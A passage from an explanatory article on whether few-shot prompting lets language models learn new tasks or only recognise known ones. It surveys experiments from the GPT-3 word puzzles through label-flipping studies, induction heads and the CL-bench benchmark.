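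- The model adapts to a particular style of a general task, such as answering questions.
- The skill is completely new, and the model learns it from the prompt.

Later researchers usually distinguish task recognition, in which the model uses the examples to identify a task it already learned in pre-training, from task learning, in which it picks up a rule it did not already have. The difference matters to anyone with an unusual task, because if models can only recognize tasks, examples of a truly new one won't help.

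### What the word puzzles showed

The best evidence for learning in the GPT-3 paper came from five word puzzles. One was the puzzle with moved letters described earlier, and these are the other four:

| Puzzle | Example | No solved examples | One | A hundred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove inserted symbols | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Unscramble all but the first two and last two letters | opoepnnt | 8.9% | 25.9% | 39.7% |
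| Unscramble all but the first and last letters | criroptuon | 2.3% | 8.6% | 15.1% |
| Reverse the word | stcejbo | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

In their results section, Brown and colleagues wrote of some artificial puzzles that GPT-3 "really does appear to learn these tasks at test time". They thought so because GPT-3 could rarely solve the puzzles without examples and the puzzles were unlikely to be in its training text, though the researchers couldn't rule that out. In Section 5, however, they left open whether few-shot prompting teaches a new task or calls up a known one.

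Their argument has a gap, because a low score without examples may only mean that the instruction was unclear. All five puzzles used the instruction to "unscramble the letters into a word", which poorly describes the puzzle that requires deleting punctuation marks. A single example would show what the task was, and adding one did produce 37 of the 59 points of improvement on that puzzle.

By contrast, GPT-3 almost never reversed a word correctly, even though the rule is simple and a hundred examples make it obvious. The examples could show GPT-3 what to do, but it still lacked the ability to do it, partly because it works with tokens rather than letters.

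### Prompting as recognition

Xie and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, worked out how few-shot prompting could succeed through recognition alone. Pre-training text comes from many different kinds of documents, so a model that predicts it well has to infer which kind it is dealing with. The same inference would work on a prompt. Written as a sum over the tasks the model knows, the prediction is:

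```
P(answer | prompt) = sum over tasks t of P(answer | t, prompt) × P(t | prompt)
```

The model averages the predictions it would make under each task it knows, giving more weight to tasks that fit the examples better. By Bayes' rule, a task's weight is proportional to how probable the task was before the prompt, multiplied by how probable the prompt is under that task.

Suppose a prompt contains film reviews with reversed labels, so that favorable reviews are marked "negative" and unfavorable ones "positive". Suppose also that the model has learned two tasks, ordinary labeling and reversed labeling, and that the reversed task has a probability of 1% before any examples. To allow for mistakes, each task assigns 90% probability to its own label and 10% to the other. Each reversed example is then nine times as likely under the reversed task as under the ordinary one.

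| Reversed examples so far | Odds, reversed to ordinary | Probability of the reversed task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 9 to 99 | 8% |
| 2 | 81 to 99 | 45% |
| 3 | 729 to 99 | 88% |

After three examples, the model gives the next review a reversed label with a probability of about 80% (0.88 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.1). Both rules were in the model from the start, and the examples only changed its estimate of which one applied. A model can therefore follow odd labels, and seem to have quickly learned a strange rule, without having learned anything new.

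The formula also implies that a task with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, however many examples the prompt contains. Xie and colleagues found such a limit in practice when they trained small models on artificial text. The models failed on prompts built from patterns that were not in their training text.

A common explanation of few-shot prompting is now that it calls up a task the model has already learned. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as a way to "activate the knowledge learned in pre-training", but also lists several rival explanations.

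### Experiments with wrong labels

Early experiments on this question mostly changed the labels in the prompt. They used models now well out of date, but they showed which explanations a good test has to rule out.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min and colleagues gave GPT-3 and several smaller models 16 examples per prompt and replaced the correct labels with random ones. Across 26 datasets, accuracy typically fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points. Accuracy depended more on the examples showing the possible labels, the kind of text and the format. If the models had been learning the task from the examples, random labels should have ruined their performance.

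The calculation above predicts this result. With two possible labels, about half of the random labels fit ordinary labeling and half fit reversed labeling. The factors of nine cancel out, so the model still gives ordinary labeling a 99% probability.

Other researchers soon showed that the labels mattered more than this suggested. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (Yoo and colleagues, 2022) found that the average hid large differences between tasks. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) looked at the models' probabilities as well as their final answers, and found that labels almost always affected the predictions. The team also had models identify who wrote each message in a private exchange between two of its members. The models improved with examples, although they could not have learned from pre-training which author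 was which. This is some of the better early evidence for learning, but the models had presumably already learned a lot about how writing styles differ.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed the labels instead of randomizing them. Small models mostly kept giving the usual answers. The largest ones followed the reversed labels, so their accuracy against the true labels fell well below the 50% expected from guessing. As the film-review example shows, they could have done this by recognizing a reversed task. A second test replaced the labels with unrelated words such as "foo" and "bar", and large models did better than small ones. The models would not have learned to connect "foo" with a bad review in pre-training, so they had to get that connection from the prompt.

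Pan and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, used both kinds of change to separate recognition from learning. A prompt with random labels shows what the task is but contains no usable rule, so it measures recognition. Replacing correct labels with arbitrary symbols hides their meaning, so the model has to learn from the examples how to use the symbols. On 16 classification datasets, even small models could recognize tasks, and neither size nor more examples helped much. Small models did poorly at learning the symbols, while large ones did better and kept improving with more examples.

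That supports Brown and colleagues' suspicion that few-shot prompting involves both. But some of what Pan and colleagues measured is learning only in a narrow sense. A model that learns that "@" stands for a good review is learning only what the symbol means, because it could already tell good reviews from bad ones.

Longer context windows later allowed prompts with hundreds of examples. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), Agarwal and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on financial news with rotated labels, so that "negative" became "neutral", "neutral" became "positive" and "positive" became "negative". With few examples, the model did much worse than with normal labels, but with hundreds it did almost as well.

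The simple Bayesian calculation doesn't fit this well. A hundred examples at nine to one each would overcome starting odds of about 10^95 to one, so the model must have got much less out of each example. Gemini also learned to classify lists of numbers by randomly generated rules, about as well as a standard statistical method. It can't have seen those particular rules in pre-training.

### Can a transformer learn a new rule?

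A language model's training text is so large that it is hard to prove the model has never seen a task. Researchers avoid this problem by training small transformers (the type of network GPT-3 uses) from scratch on numbers alone. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg et al., 2022) trained them on pairs of inputs and outputs related by a linear rule, with a different rule for each sequence. Given examples of a new rule, the trained network predicted the next output about as accurately as least squares, the standard method for fitting a line to data.

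How varied the training rules are makes a big difference. Take a one-number version of the task, in which each output is the input times some fixed number:

```
2 → 6
5 → 15
4 → ?
```

The multiplier is 3, so the answer is 12. A network that can only choose among multipliers it saw in training, say 2 and 5, would answer close to 8, because 2 fits the examples better than 5. Raventós and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, found both behaviors. A transformer trained on a small set of rules treated every new problem as if it had to come from that set, but with enough different rules in training, it handled new ones about as well as a general statistical method would.

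More variety is not always better, though. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, analyzed a simplified transformer for which they could calculate the error exactly. In their setup, the output depends on a list of inputs x and a list of hidden weights w, plus noise:

```
y = x · w + noise
```

The training sequences draw w from a fixed number of tasks, and the test draws a new w that may come from a different distribution. One of the two parts of the error measures the mismatch between training and test tasks, and it is large when the test tasks vary in ways that the training tasks hardly do. Adding training tasks steadily reduces the error if the two sets match well, but can increase it if they match badly. This measure of mismatch also predicted the errors of ordinary transformers trained on the problem.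 Letey and colleagues also found that training on exactly the kind of tasks used in the test is not always best.

These networks do infer rules that they did not see in training. But they do so with a line-fitting method that they acquired in training, so one could equally well say that they recognized a regression problem. Whether this counts as a new task depends on how broadly one defines "task". Brown and colleagues noted that it is also unclear what humans learn from scratch and what they take from earlier examples.

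### What happens inside the model

Another approach is to look for the mechanism. In 2022 Anthropic researchers published *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Tom Brown was one of the authors, along with several others who had worked on GPT-3. An attention head is a part of a transformer that brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The researchers studied heads that continue repeated patterns, which they called induction heads. Suppose a text mentions a "Zorvik Blemp" and later uses "Zorvik" again:

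```
Zorvik Blemp arrived late. Everyone was waiting for Zorvik ____
```

An earlier head marks "Blemp" as the word that came after "Zorvik" (words here stand in for tokens). When "Zorvik" appears again, the induction head finds that mark and makes "Blemp" more likely as the next word. This can work even with a name that appears nowhere in the training text, because the head needs only the repetition.

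Induction heads appeared quite suddenly early in training, just when the models got much better at using earlier text to predict later text. In small models, disabling these heads removed much of that ability. The evidence for larger models was mostly correlational. It also relied on a broad measure, how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than early ones, rather than on performance at few-shot tasks. Still, some of these heads matched patterns more loosely, for example across a text and its translation, which is closer to what a few-shot prompt requires.

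More recently, researchers have studied how models represent the task. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, gave Google's Gemma 3 models prompts containing example questions and answers for tasks such as finding antonyms. They copied the network's internal activity at the last colon, just before the answer, and inserted it at the same place in a prompt with no examples. This often made the model do the task as if it had read the examples.

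On 12 of 14 simple tasks, the copied activity worked better when the original prompt contained more examples, so the models were combining information from several of them. On the other two tasks, which involved counting colors or fruits in a short list, the models improved with examples, but the copied activity restored less than half of their accuracy, even after 32 examples. Li and colleagues suggest that counting may require steps that the models don't compress into one position.

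They also found that a simple classifier could identify the task from the network's activity almost anywhere in the prompt, while copying worked well only from a few positions, mainly the colon before an answer. The information that identifies the task therefore seems to be separate from the state that makes the model perform it. This is better evidence about how models use examples than about whether the task is new to them, since any large language model's pre-training data includes antonyms.

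### Examples of unfamiliar tasks

de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, argues that few-shot prompting does meet a standard mathematical definition of learning. Roughly, a system learns if enough examples make it reliably accurate on new cases from the same source. The experiments in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* covered four language models and nine families of formal tasks, which involve strings that follow precisely defined rules. Each prompt contained between 0 and 100 examples, and each model made 1.89 million predictions.

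With more examples, accuracy rose and the differences between models and prompt styles shrank. But the models did worse when the test strings differed from those in the prompt, especially when prompted to reason step by step. They also scored quite differently on formally similar tasks. de Wynter concludes that the models pick up regularities in the prompt and that this is not a robust way to learn. The definition of learning only requires success on cases from the same source, so a model can satisfy it and still miss the underlying rule.

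Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, reached a similar middle position. They found that in-context learning is more than memorization of the training text but less than an independent symbolic algorithm, which would apply a rule the same way whatever the content.

### CL-bench and new material in the prompt

In practice, people who want a model to do something new usually give it a manual or a set of rules. CL-bench, a test by Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Tencent and Fudan University, measures how well models learn from such material. Experts wrote 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. The contexts contain invented, altered or very obscure information, such as the legal system of a fictional country or the documentation for a fleet of delivery drones. The model they tested without the contexts solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so its knowledge from pre-training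 was almost useless by itself.

With the contexts, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average. The best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%.

These scores are low partly because the marking is strict. Each task has 16.6 requirements on average, and an answer has to meet all of them. If a model met each requirement 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. More than half of GPT-5.1's failures involved ignoring something in the context, and over 60% involved misusing the context (one answer can fail in several ways). Some requirements concern the format of the answer, but format errors were less common, appearing in 35% of failures.

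The tasks closest to few-shot learning are those in which the model has to find a pattern in data. The ten models solved only about 12% of the category containing these tasks, which also includes simulated environments. Dou and colleagues take this as a sign that discovering a rule is harder for models than applying one. The detailed results support this less clearly. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks with experimental data, well above its overall score, while observational data and simulations lowered the average.

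The best score had risen by only about one point by July 2026, when Tencent published new scores with the release of its Hy3 model. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 24.8% and Hy3 23.8%, according to a Chinese news article, 字母榜's *混元3正式版拿了高分，腾讯全家桶可以放心用了* (2026). Hy3 clearly improved on Tencent's previous model, which scored 17.2%. These figures don't include the stronger models released since then.

Models can do somewhat better if they study the material first. In *From Context to Skills*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had one copy of a model write practice questions about a context and another try to answer them. Further copies marked the answers and turned the mistakes into a short written guide to the context's rules. In their tests, adding the guide to the prompt raised the share of CL-bench that GPT-5.1 solved from 21.1% to 25.8%, and GPT-4.1's share from 11.1% to 16.5%. The weights didn't change,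 and everything in the guide was either in the context or inferred from it. Some of the original failures therefore happened because the models didn't work out the rules on a first reading, though they could use them once the guide spelled them out.
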